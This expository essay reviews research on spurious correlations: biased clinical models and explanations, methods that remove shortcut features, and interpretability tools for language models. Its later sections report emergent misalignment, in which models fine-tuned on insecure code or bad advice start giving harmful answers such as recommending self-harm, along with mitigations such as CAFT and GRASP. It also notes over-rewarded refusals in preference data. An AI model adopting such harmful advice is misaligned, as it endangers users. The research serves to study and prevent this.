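Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, quote an example from Jenna Wiens, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan. If doctors often miss heart failure in women, medical records undercount their cases, and a model trained on those records could learn that being female lowers the risk.

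Suppose that 10% of men and 10% of women have heart failure, and that doctors find 90% of the men's cases but only 60% of the women's. The records show rates of 9% and 6%. Suppose instead that doctors find 90% of the cases in both sexes, but only 6.7% of women have the disease. The records again show 9% and 6%, so the model learns the same pattern and gets the same score on a random split. An expert should remove the pattern in the first case and keep it in the second, but the model's curves look the same in both. To choose correctly, the expert has to know something about how the diagnoses were made, such as whether women got the same tests as men with the same symptoms.

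Surprise is therefore a poor guide to whether a pattern is false. A pattern may surprise a doctor because it comes from a quirk of the records, or because it is real and the doctor didn't know about it. A false pattern that fits the doctor's beliefs won't surprise them. Even specialists misjudge patterns, as the experts' age ranges in the pneumonia project showed. Whether a pattern is right also depends on how people will use the model. The asthma rule was wrong for a hospital but right for an insurer.

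### Removing a feature that seems spurious

Even when people correctly judge a feature to be spurious, removing it may not improve the model. Researchers already knew that removal can lower accuracy because the proper features are too noisy to replace the spurious one, as with the cows and camels, or because the removal damages the proper features too. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, found a third reason, which applies even when the proper features fully determine the answer and remain intact.

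In their simplest example, the true answer is $y = 2z_1 + 2z_2$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the proper features. The spurious feature is $s = z_1 + \alpha z_2$ for some number $\alpha$. There is one training example, with $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, so $s = 1$ and $y = 2$. It contains no information about the effect of $z_2$. Training picks the weights that fit the example with the smallest sum of squares:

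- Without $s$, the model puts a weight of 2 on $z_1$ and 0 on $z_2$. The sum of squares is 4.
- With $s$, it puts a weight of 1 on $z_1$ and 1 on $s$. The sum of squares is only 2.

Substituting the definition of $s$ into the second model gives the prediction $2z_1 + \alpha z_2$. The true weight on $z_2$ is 2, so this model is more accurate than the first if $\alpha$ is between 0 and 4, and less accurate if $\alpha$ is negative or above 4. At $\alpha = 2$, deleting the spurious feature would turn a perfect model into one that ignores $z_2$.

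A person who reads the second model sees only that the cue $s$ has as much weight as $z_1$. Khani and Liang prove that, in models of this kind, knowing the link between the cue and the label is almost never enough to determine whether removing the cue will help, even if the link is the same in training and in use. The effect also depends on how the proper features vary in the new data. This problem shrinks as the training data cover more of the possible variation.

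They found similar effects in neural networks. In one experiment, a network had to tell whether a celebrity in a photograph was wearing lipstick. One version also received a label for whether the person was wearing earrings, the spurious feature.

| Group | Share of photographs | Accuracy with the earring label | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
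| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Removing the label lowered overall accuracy by one percentage point but raised it for the two groups with lipstick or earrings but not both. If all four groups were equally common, removing the label would raise accuracy from 73.3% to 77.6%. Whether removing it was a mistake therefore depends on the mix of photographs people will use the network on. The second network may also still use earrings to some extent, because they remain visible in the photographs.

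In another experiment, removing 17 words for groups of people, such as "gay" and "black", from a model that detects toxic comments lowered its overall accuracy from 90.1% to 89.0%. Accuracy on harmless comments containing "gay" rose by 19 points, but accuracy on toxic comments containing it fell by 40 points. A moderator who called the word spurious would therefore have been right about many harmless comments but wrong about many insults. Khani and Liang note that the same comment can be insulting about one group and harmless about another, so the words carry real information. The labels were also not fully reliable, since the raters had marked "username is gay" as toxic.

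Removing one cue can also make a model rely more on another. Khani and Liang removed hair colour as a cue from a model that had used both hair colour and earrings to detect lipstick. Its accuracy on people with earrings but no lipstick fell from 37.0% to 33.3%.

They recovered some of the lost accuracy with unlabelled data. They had the model that uses the cue label 50,000 more photographs, then used those labels and the original ones to train a model without the cue. This model was 83.2% accurate on the lipstick task and kept nearly all of the improvement for people wearing only earrings. On the toxic comments, the method recovered about half of the lost accuracy.

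### A trial with biased models

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether clinicians ignore a biased model's prediction when they also see a heatmap that reveals the bias. The randomised trial included 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states.

Each clinician worked through up to nine vignettes (short case descriptions) of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. Each vignette gave the patient's symptoms, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinician judged how likely the cause was to be pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term narrowing of the airways. The first two vignettes came without AI, to measure the clinician's normal accuracy. The next six included a model's scores for the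 three diagnoses, and the last included advice from an imaginary colleague.

In three of the six AI vignettes, the scores came from a standard model. In the other three they came from a model with a bias that the researchers had built in. According to the trial's registration, which Syfrah reproduces, each clinician met one of three biases:

- The model always gave a high score for heart failure if the patient's body mass index was 30 or more.
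- It always gave a high score for pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older.
- It always gave a high score for COPD if someone had applied a certain filter to the X-ray.

The scores for the other two diagnoses were the standard ones. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap of the X-ray whenever a score was above 50 out of 100. Nobody told the clinicians which kind of model they were using.

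Without AI, the clinicians got 73.0% of the diagnoses right. The table shows how this changed.

| What the clinician saw | Change in accuracy, percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The heatmaps reduced the harm from the biased model by 2.3 points, but the confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have had no effect. Even a benefit of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians about four points worse off than with no model. The Hospitalist reports that most of the loss came from diagnosing conditions that the patient didn't have. One would expect this from models that always give certain patients a high score.

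Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the heatmaps marked areas of the X-ray unrelated to the disease, and that the team had expected clinicians to notice this and discount the predictions. For patients over 80, for example, the explanation pointed to low bone density, according to Malcom and Smith.

Even with a heatmap like that, the clinician has to see that the marked bones have nothing to do with pneumonia, guess that the model is using them to judge age, and conclude that the pneumonia score deserves little weight. The clinician has to do this while trying to diagnose a patient, and a high pneumonia score looks reasonable for an 85-year-old who can't breathe properly. The other two scores come from the standard model, which may add to the impression that the system works.

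The trial measured diagnoses, so it can't distinguish clinicians who missed the problem from those who noticed it and followed the score anyway. It was also a web survey without real patients, and the participants were younger than average for the profession. Radiologists, who specialize in reading X-rays, might have made better use of the heatmaps. But clinicians like those in the trial would use such a model to decide on treatment, and the heatmaps did not work as a safeguard for them.

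### Checking a model before use

An auditor who examines a model before anyone uses it has a much easier job than the clinicians in the trial did. Suppose half of the patients over 80 with respiratory failure have pneumonia. A perfectly accurate model would give high scores to three such patients in a row about one time in eight, so a clinician who sees three high scores has little reason to suspect a problem. An auditor with the records of 100 such patients would see 100 high scores, when an accurate model would give about 50.

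The auditor can find this without a heatmap by sorting the predictions by age. MIT describes a study of chest X-ray models that did well overall on held-out images, but most were more accurate for one sex or race than for another. Finding such gaps takes only the predictions, the correct diagnoses and some facts about the patients.

Explanations can help the auditor decide where to look. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M) for AI-powered clinical decision support* recommends checking whether features such as age, race or length of stay have disproportionate importance across the whole model, and combining this with measures of how fairly the model treats different groups. A high importance for age gives the auditor a reason to compare the groups, but it doesn't prove bias, since age affects the risk of many diseases.

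An auditor who notices the bias can have the developers correct the model or keep it out of the hospital, while a clinician who notices it during a case can only ignore that score and must remember to do the same in later cases. Jabbour calls for careful validation to find biased behaviour before hospitals start using a model.

Auditors can still miss things, because they have to think of sorting by age. The X-ray filter would be harder to find, since the hospital may not have recorded which images went through it. The positive results for people reading a model's patterns, such as the asthma rule and the newsgroup experiments, mostly come from settings like an audit, where the readers had time to study the model itself and no other task. The trial shows that those results don't carry over to people who see an explanation alongside a prediction they have to act on.

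### Transparent models and written explanations

Clinicians might have done better with a model they could read than with a heatmap. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested a similar idea in randomised experiments with 3,800 people. Participants made predictions with the help of models that behaved identically but differed in how many features they used and whether their workings were visible.

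People who saw a transparent model with few features were better at working out what it would predict. But they were no better at following the model when doing so would have helped them, and transparency made people worse at noticing and correcting a sizable mistake. The researchers suspect information overload.

These results count against the view that readable models let people catch errors, but they don't refute it. The participants had to notice that a prediction was badly off in a particular case, while a doctor who reads through a model's curves looks for a rule that is wrong in general. A person can be good at the second task and bad at the first. The experiments are better evidence against expecting busy users to supervise a transparent model.

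The participants who could best predict the model's answers got no better at deciding when to follow them. People's success at predicting the wolf-and-husky classifier's answers may therefore be weak evidence of whether they would have overruled it.

Explanations in words might be easier to use than heatmaps or lists of weights. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 difficult cases with images. One group worked alone. The others got advice from GPT-4, a 2023 language model, as a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

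The radiologists who got step-by-step reasoning did best, scoring 12.2 percentage points above those who worked alone and 7.2 points above those who got a single diagnosis. But some of the benefit must come from better advice, because GPT-4's own diagnoses were also more accurate in that format. It was right in 80% of the cases with step-by-step reasoning and 75% with a single diagnosis. When it gave a list, the first item was right in 65%.

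Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. After adjusting for whether the advice was right, they still found an advantage for step-by-step reasoning. When they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the radiologists got 94.0% of the cases right with step-by-step reasoning and 89.6% with a single diagnosis, but the reasoning had no significant effect. These cases were few and mostly easy, so the analysis could have missed a real effect.

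The rates at which radiologists followed wrong advice are more informative about whether explanations expose errors:

| Format | Wrong diagnosis, correct explanation | Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| List of five | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | no such cases | 30.4% |

Radiologists followed GPT-4's wrong diagnoses about as often when it gave faulty step-by-step reasoning as when it gave little or no reasoning. This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' conclusion that the reasoning helps physicians identify errors, although the comparison is rough because GPT-4 was wrong on different cases in different formats. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses much more often when GPT-4 gave a list. The list resembles the way doctors are taught to think, which may have made its first item more persuasive. GPT-4's errors here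 were also about single patients, and doctors may find those easier to catch than a bias that produces a believable answer every time.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies with clinicians and suggests that the type of explanation matters. Heatmaps and similar methods tend to improve clinicians' opinion of a system, but their effect on decisions is unclear. In several studies, explanations based on similar examples or understandable concepts were also associated with better results on objective measures. The reviewers call the evidence methodologically fragile and rate any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias. If heatmaps raise trust without improving decisions, a hospital that chooses a system based on clinicians' opinions could easily choose a bad one.

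### Correcting a model once the cue is known

Once someone has decided that a cue is spurious, developers can remove it from the model, rebalance the data so that it no longer predicts the label, or penalise the model for using it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared five such methods on image networks that had already learned a shortcut.

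Two of them need a direction $v$ that stands for the cue in the network's internal activity, much like the directions in the concept tests. P-ClArC removes the cue by moving every image to the same position along that direction:

$$h(a) = a - v\,\big(v \cdot (a - z)\big)$$

Here $a$ is the internal activity for an image, $v$ has length 1, and $z$ is the average activity for images without the cue. If the activity had only two coordinates and the second stood for the cue, an image at (3, 5) would move to (3, 1) when images without the cue average 1 on that coordinate. RR-ClArC leaves the activity alone and adds a penalty to the training error, which grows when a small move along $v$ changes the network's output $f$:

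$$L = L_{\text{labels}} + \lambda\,\big(\nabla_a f(a) \cdot v\big)^2$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. The network keeps the shortcut if $\lambda$ is too small and may get worse at the task if it is too large.

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer of the network, using a small set with the same number of images for each combination of label and cue. Group DRO, the training method that Sagawa and colleagues used on Waterbirds, gives more weight to the groups with the largest errors.

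The fifth method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), creates the missing examples:

1. Alter a training image as little as possible until the network changes its answer. For a cow on grass, this might mean turning the grass into sand.
2. Ask an expert whether the altered image really belongs to the new class.
3. If it doesn't, add it to the training data with its original label. The cow on sand goes in as a cow.
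4. Retrain the last layer on the enlarged collection.

CFKD can work even if the cue and the label always appear together in the data, as with the polar bears that were always in snow. The expert doesn't have to name the cue beforehand.

Delzer and Bender made the task hard on purpose. Most of their datasets had 800 images for training and 200 for choosing between models, and the rarest groups had 8 images in the first set and 2 in the second. The cues included background brightness, a watermark, a person's gender, and the colour that a hospital's equipment gives to tissue images. One dataset, of ovarian follicles, had a natural cue and more images. The table averages the results over all nine settings. Average group accuracy is the mean accuracy across the four groups, with each group counted equally.

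| Method | What it needs to know about the cue | Average group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | nothing | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| DFR | cue labels for a balanced set | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | cue labels for every image | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | cue labels for some images | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | cue labels for some images | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | an expert's verdict on altered images | 84.1% | 63.4% |

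CFKD had the highest average group accuracy in six of the nine settings, but the comparison probably favours it. Bender helped devise the method, and the "expert" was a second network trained on a balanced version of the data, which a real developer would not have. DFR works best with fresh data for the last layer, but here it had to reuse images the network had already memorised. The researchers also tested only one network design, on images with two classes and one planned cue at a time.

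These results look better than those of Khani and Liang, partly because average group accuracy counts a gain in a rare group as much as a loss in a common one. Correction still lowered worst-group accuracy in 3 of the 45 combinations of method and setting, including a drop from 42.1% to 36.2% with CFKD on one version of the tissue images.

Developers also struggle to tell whether a correction has worked when they have so few examples of the rare groups. If a group has only two images, a model that guesses gets both right a quarter of the time, so at least one of 20 guessing models will almost certainly get both right. The problem is worst for methods with many settings to tune. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC often looked much better on the images used for choosing a model than on the test images.

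Four of the five methods also need labels for the cue, which few datasets have. Delzer and Bender tried to obtain the labels with SpRAy, a program that groups images by the similarity of their heatmaps. It was reliable only for the simplest cue, the brightness of the background. In the watermark data, only 6 of the 30 photographs it assigned to one rare group belonged there. In four of the nine settings, the labels were too poor to use. Sometimes SpRAy grouped the images by something other than the cue, such as a black bar across some of the tissue images or the colour behind the celebrities.

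The researchers got their best groupings by inspecting plots by eye, and they already knew which cue they were looking for. They doubt that someone without that knowledge could have reproduced the results. CFKD doesn't need the labels, but it depends on the expert. When it failed on the tissue images, Delzer and Bender couldn't find out why. The altered images looked plausible to them, but they lacked the medical knowledge to judge whether they showed cancerous tissue.

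## Whether this works for language models

A doctor can look through the 56 graphs of Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model. Nobody can check a large language model this way, because it has far too many patterns and people can't read them in their raw form. A tool might still pick out the few patterns that matter for one task and make them readable, so that a person has to judge only those. Researchers have built several such tools since 2024, and some of the newest try to work without human judgment.

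### Sparse autoencoders

When a language model processes a word, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers. Most of these numbers respond to many unrelated things, so looking at them one by one explains little. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the whole list as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \epsilon(x)$$

Here $x$ is the list of numbers, $v_i$ is feature $i$'s fixed direction, and $f_i(x)$ is how active the feature is. The constant $b$ is the same for every word, and $\epsilon(x)$ is the part of $x$ that the autoencoder does not reproduce. Training keeps $\epsilon(x)$ small but also penalises activity, so most features are zero for any given word. Many features then each respond to one recognisable thing, such as words associated with women.

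The autoencoder's features come without names, so a person or another language model has to look at the texts in which a feature is most active and work out what they have in common.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders for every layer of Pythia-70M and got more than half a million features, even though this language model is tiny by current standards. The autoencoders also failed to capture 1–15% of the variation in the network's activity, and anyone reading the features would miss a cue in that part.

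### SHIFT: reading 67 features instead of half a million

The same researchers proposed a method called SHIFT, which narrows the reading down to the features that one classifier uses:

1. Estimate how much each feature contributes to the classifier's accuracy on its training data, and keep those with a large effect.
2. Read the texts that activate each remaining feature most, and judge whether the feature is relevant to the task.
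3. Set the irrelevant features to zero whenever the classifier runs.
4. If necessary, train the edited classifier a little more on the same data.

Testing each feature separately in step 1 would take too long. If $m$ is the classifier's error, a gradient gives an estimate for all features at once:

$$\text{effect of removing feature } i \;\approx\; -f_i\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}$$

For more accuracy, Marks and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten steps as the feature faded to zero.

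The researchers tried SHIFT on a classifier that reads short biographies and tells professors from nurses. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so a classifier that recognised only gender would have got a perfect score on a random split. Step 1 left 67 features, of which the researchers judged 55 irrelevant. The table shows results on data with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

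| Classifier | Answers that match the profession | Answers that match the gender | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After SHIFT and more training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT therefore did almost as well as training on balanced data, without any labelled examples of male nurses or female professors. For comparison, the researchers used the balanced data, which a developer in this position wouldn't have, to find the 55 features that contributed most to recognising gender, and removed those instead. Accuracy was again 88.5%, but worst-group accuracy was only 62.9%, so choosing features by reading them worked at least as well as choosing them with the balanced data.

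Marks and colleagues say SHIFT works even if nobody knows the cue in advance. Their experiment doesn't test this, because they chose the cue and then judged the features themselves.

The cue was also an easy one. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a later critique, deleted pronouns and gendered titles such as "Mr" from the biographies and trained a new classifier on what was left. Without an autoencoder, this classifier reached 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% in the worst group. Accuracy was 86.5% with the layer of the network that Marks and colleagues had used. A developer has to suspect gender before deleting the words, and the reading could still help with that. But a list of the words most strongly linked to each profession would probably have raised the same suspicion. Autoencoders would be more useful for a cue that isn't a word.

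### Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning

SHIFT removes features from a classifier that has already learned to use them. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, try to prevent the learning. Their method, CAFT, is for fine-tuning, which means training a finished language model further on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose. It works as follows:

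1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way.
2. Find directions in the network's activity that the fine-tuning uses. One option is to subtract the original model's activity from the fine-tuned model's and compute the principal components, which are the directions along which the difference varies most. The other is to use the features of a sparse autoencoder.
3. Look at texts that score very high or very low on each direction, and describe what the direction stands for.
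4. Mark the directions that the model should not use for the task.
5. Fine-tune the original model again, projecting out the marked directions at every step.

Projecting out means subtracting the part of the activity that lies along the marked directions. If $h$ is the activity and $v_1, \dots, v_k$ are the marked directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the network continues with

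$$h' = h - \sum_{i=1}^{k} v_i\,(v_i \cdot h)$$

For example, if the activity had two coordinates and the second stood for gender, (3, 5) and (3, −5) would both become (3, 0). The later layers would receive the same input in both cases, so they can't learn to rely on gender at that point. The training signal sent back to the earlier layers also has no component along the gender direction. After fine-tuning, the model runs without the projection.

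None of this requires data from deployment. Casademunt and colleagues looked only at the fine-tuning data and the fine-tuned model's answers to generic prompts.

### When the cue is in every example

In two of the three tasks, the cue pointed to the right answer in every fine-tuning example. In the first, the model was supposed to choose the pronoun that fit a sentence grammatically, but a link between gender and profession also gave the answer. In the second, each prompt had two multiple-choice questions on different topics, such as sports and sentiment, and the model was supposed to answer one and ignore the other.

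As with the polar bears that are always in snow, no split of the data can expose the cue. When the researchers reversed the cue in new test data, ordinary fine-tuned models did badly on the pronouns and on most pairs of questions, with accuracy near 0% in some cases. These models had learned nothing useful except the cue. With CAFT, accuracy rose to nearly 100% in some cases. *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation* (2025), an earlier paper by the same team, reports that the method removed the gender cue completely and succeeded in 10 of 16 versions of the two-question task.

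The fine-tuning data didn't show which rule the developers wanted, so the people who marked the directions supplied that information. Imitative generalisation also relies on human judgement to choose between rules that fit the data equally well, but it remains a proposal, whereas Casademunt and colleagues ran their method on language models. Their result is good evidence that a person's judgement can replace missing data once a tool has isolated the cue.

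The evidence that people would notice such a cue is much weaker. The researchers had built the tasks and knew that gender or the second question was the problem. In the study by Adebayo and colleagues, participants who had not been warned about the problem did not clearly reject faulty models.

CAFT also failed when the tool couldn't isolate the cue. One version of the two-question task paired a question about subject-verb agreement with one about pronouns, and the researchers struggled to find features for one that weren't also features for the other. The same problem occurred with heatmaps of kit foxes and red foxes, where the marked regions looked alike for both classes. Someone can reject a pattern only if the tool shows it separately from the patterns worth keeping.

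### Insecure code and harmful advice

The third task was about emergent misalignment. A language model fine-tuned to write insecure code may also start to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, for example by recommending self-harm. Writing insecure code and acting maliciously in general fit the fine-tuning data equally well, and the model partly learns the general behavior.

Casademunt and colleagues found directions that responded to text about crime, violence or secrets, and projected them out. Projecting out principal components made harmful answers 18 times rarer in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 6 times rarer in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, and both models could still write insecure code. Autoencoder features worked less well than principal components on this task, but better on the other two.

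To check whether CAFT had simply made the models learn less of everything, the researchers trained other models on fewer examples of insecure code. At the same level of insecure coding, these were much more misaligned than the CAFT models. Using directions that people had chosen by reading also reduced misalignment more than using random or top-ranked ones, so the reading helped. It took a lot of manual work, though, and when the researchers had language models describe the directions instead, the descriptions were worse than people's.

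Nadaf (2026) tested a similar projection on another Qwen model in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf had the model process the same answers after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and again after one that described the speaker as cautious, then took the directions from the difference in activity. Projecting out these directions during fine-tuning on bad advice lowered the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while projecting out random directions left it at 27.5%.

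However, the model also stopped giving the bad advice it had been trained to give, and its score for how well it had learned this narrow behaviour fell from 0.902 to 0. The fall is partly due to the scoring, which used the same ratings as the misalignment measure, but Nadaf can't rule out that the projection removed the model's ability to play any bad character. This is less encouraging than the CAFT result for a developer who wants to keep the narrow behaviour and remove the misalignment.

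### What a marked direction does in training

A developer can describe a direction correctly and still not know what projecting it out will do. The projection sets the activity along the direction to zero, which has no special meaning there. P-ClArC, a similar correction for image networks, instead sets it to the average for images without the cue. In some models, setting the activity to zero may push towards misalignment. Training then need not make the model misaligned, because the projection already does, and the misalignment disappears when the developer removes the projection.

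After a reader raised this possibility, the CAFT researchers ran two further versions, one that changed only the activity and one that blocked only the training signal. For one of their two models, changing the activity worked almost as well as the full method. For the other, it didn't help at all, and blocking the signal produced most of the full method's effect. The researchers don't know why the models differ, and the people who marked the directions could not have foreseen the difference from the texts they read.

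A model can also learn the unwanted behaviour despite the projection. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) selected autoencoder features by testing whether adding each one to the original model's activity increased harmful answers, and whether steering the misaligned model in the opposite direction reduced them. Penalising the use of these features during fine-tuning suppressed misalignment, but it returned with longer training.

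### Letting a language model propose the patterns

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, try to take people out of the process for text classifiers. Their program works in stages:

1. A language model gets batches of training texts without their labels. It proposes surface patterns that recur but are not logically necessary for the task, and writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. One such pattern is that the second of two sentences contains a negation.
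2. A second language model checks the code against examples, and the first one repairs it if necessary. The program then merges duplicates.
3. The program runs every pattern on the training data and keeps those with a clear statistical link to a label, provided the link reappears in a part of the data set aside for this purpose.
4. For each remaining pattern, it looks at texts that have the pattern but a different label from the one the pattern suggests. If the classifier doesn't choose the suggested label unusually often there, the program drops the pattern.
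5. A language model rewrites texts to remove the pattern without changing the right answer. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and another language model confirms that the answer is the same.
6. The program compares the classifier's output before and after the edit.

The last comparison uses the change in the probability of the suggested label $y$:

$$\Delta p = p(y \mid x_{\text{edited}}) - p(y \mid x)$$

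If removing the pattern significantly lowers this probability on average, the classifier was using the pattern. Each pattern is a piece of code, so it can also divide the data into groups for retraining, a task that otherwise requires people to label the cue.

On MNLI, the collection of sentence pairs, UNMASK produced ten patterns, including the shared words and the negations that earlier researchers had found by hand. The edits confirmed that BERT used nine of them and that RoBERTa, a similar model with more training, used six. Neither model used the pattern of "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second, although this pattern raised the odds of a contradiction tenfold. Retraining with the confirmed patterns raised BERT's accuracy on McCoy and colleagues' test sentences by up to 12.6 points, to 65.0%, compared with 50% for guessing.

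The program also did well on toxic comments. Six of its ten patterns contained words for groups of people. These patterns covered six of the eight groups that human annotators had labelled in the dataset, missing men and women. Retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, about the same as the published 70.1% for the same method with human labels.

In UNMASK, the instructions mostly determine which patterns count as spurious. The language models must look for surface patterns and must keep the right answer unchanged when they edit, so a pattern counts as a shortcut if removing it changes the classifier's output while the right answer stays the same. In Ravuru and Srivastava's check on film reviews, words of praise were strongly linked to positive labels, but editing them out while keeping the opinion didn't change the classifier's output much, and the program reported no shortcuts.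 The researchers consider this correct, since such words express what the task measures.

The rule suits tasks in which anyone can tell the right answer from the text. It wouldn't catch the asthma rule, because a patient's asthma is part of the meaning, and nobody can remove it and know that the right answer is still the same. Ravuru and Srivastava note that their program can't find patterns of topic or style, which can't be written in a line of code. Their edits may also change more than the pattern, although people checked 100 of them and found that 94 kept the right answer.

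Another of their experiments shows why someone still needs to look at the output. They ran the first three stages on examples of good and bad answers by language models, which developers use to decide which answers to reward. In the safety part of the data, apologetic refusals predicted the label perfectly wherever they occurred. The statistics are the same whether a refusal is the right response to a dangerous request or a habit that is rewarded too much in the data.

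### Finding the direction without labels

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, go further and describe a method, GRASP, that needs neither a description of the cue nor labels for it. It fine-tunes the model twice:

1. Fine-tune in the ordinary way, and record how each weight matrix changed.
2. For each matrix, find the largest single component of the change. This consists of a direction $v$ that the layer reads from its input and a direction $u$ that it writes to its output.
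3. Discard the fine-tuned model and start again from the original. At every training step, remove this component from the gradient $g$ before updating the weights:

$$g \leftarrow g - \langle g, uv^\top\rangle\, uv^\top$$

Unlike CAFT, this method does not edit the network's activations. The model can still use what it had already learned about the concept, and the method is meant only to stop fine-tuning from adding to it.

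The largest component is the spurious one only under certain assumptions. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues assume that the cue pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, while the task consists of many subtopics that push in different directions. They also assume that "spurious means surprising": the original model doesn't expect the cue to go with the task, so the cue causes larger changes. Let $a$ be the strength of the cue's push, $t$ the strength of the task's, and $r$ the number of directions over which the task is spread. With a large dataset, the match between the component found and the true cue, where 1 is perfect, is at least about

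$$1 - \frac{2t}{a\sqrt{r}}$$

If the cue pushes five times as hard as the task and the task has 16 directions, the match is at least 0.9. If the cue and the task push equally hard and the task has only one direction, the formula gives a lower bound of −1, which guarantees nothing.

The main experiment again used insecure code and a model with 32 billion parameters. "Passes" in the table are runs through the fine-tuning data.

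| Method | What identifies the direction | Misaligned answers | Insecure code on test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | nothing | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, principal components | people's reading | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT, autoencoder features | people's reading | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| Gradient projection, one pass | labelled answers | 0.6% | 78.8% |
| Gradient projection, two passes | labelled answers | 3.3% | 93.6% |
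| GRASP, three passes | largest weight change | 0.0% | 92.3% |

GRASP did best on misalignment and lost almost none of the trained skill. The CAFT figures are credited to the CAFT researchers, so they may come from a slightly different evaluation. The comparison with the labelled direction is cleaner. Misalignment returned in the second pass with the labelled direction, as it did in *BLOCK-EM*, but not with GRASP.

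In a smaller model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, GRASP reduced misaligned answers from 2.7% to 0.5%. The third experiment used financial advice from Reddit, which the researchers had selected so that 70% of it leaned politically right. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of a right-leaning answer on other political topics from 0.336 to 0.473, and GRASP kept it to 0.397. With GRASP, the model's financial answers scored 0.99 out of 5 for substance, compared with 0.77 after ordinary fine-tuning and 1.69 before any fine-tuning.

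Nadaf's experiments give some reason for caution. Removing the reckless-speaker directions from the weight gradient had no effect: 26.6% of answers were misaligned, compared with 26.7% without the change. But those directions came from the network's activity, while GRASP's come from the weights. In a closer comparison, Nadaf blocked directions taken from the weight changes of three misaligned models, and the share of misaligned answers fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%, which could be chance. Neither test copies GRASP exactly, but they suggest its success depends on details of the model or the directions.

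GRASP relies on an assumption to decide what is spurious. It always returns a largest component, even when the assumption fails, and a developer can't calculate the guarantee without already knowing how strongly the cue and the task each influence the model. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues chose datasets that plausibly fit the assumption. But if a company fine-tunes a model to answer in an unusual style, the style could be the largest and most surprising change, and GRASP would remove what the company wanted. Some harmful cues also aren't surprising. A language model is trained on a great deal of text in which nurses are women, so the link between gender and profession might cause too small a change to stand out.

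The researchers partly concede this. They suggest that a developer can inspect the component and make "a domain-informed judgment" about whether to remove it. This returns the decision to a person, who considers one pattern per matrix instead of half a million features. But the component is a pair of directions, and someone still has to work out what it means.

### How far to trust a reading

Every method in which people read directions assumes that the descriptions of those directions are right. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that current descriptions often aren't reliable enough. Changing one feature can affect several behaviours, the same change can work on one text and fail on a similar one, and several different features may seem to explain the same behaviour.

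*Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) reports a case of the first problem. Removing certain autoencoder features from Google's Gemma-2-9B reduced stereotypes about race, gender and professions without making the model worse at recognising names. But in tasks about education, removing features selected in the same way increased overall bias.

Like models, descriptions can also fail on new data. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers looked at chats and found a feature for refusing requests, but it did not carry over to ordinary web text. They add that autoencoders have helped find simple spurious patterns but often fail on out-of-distribution data, where developers most need them.

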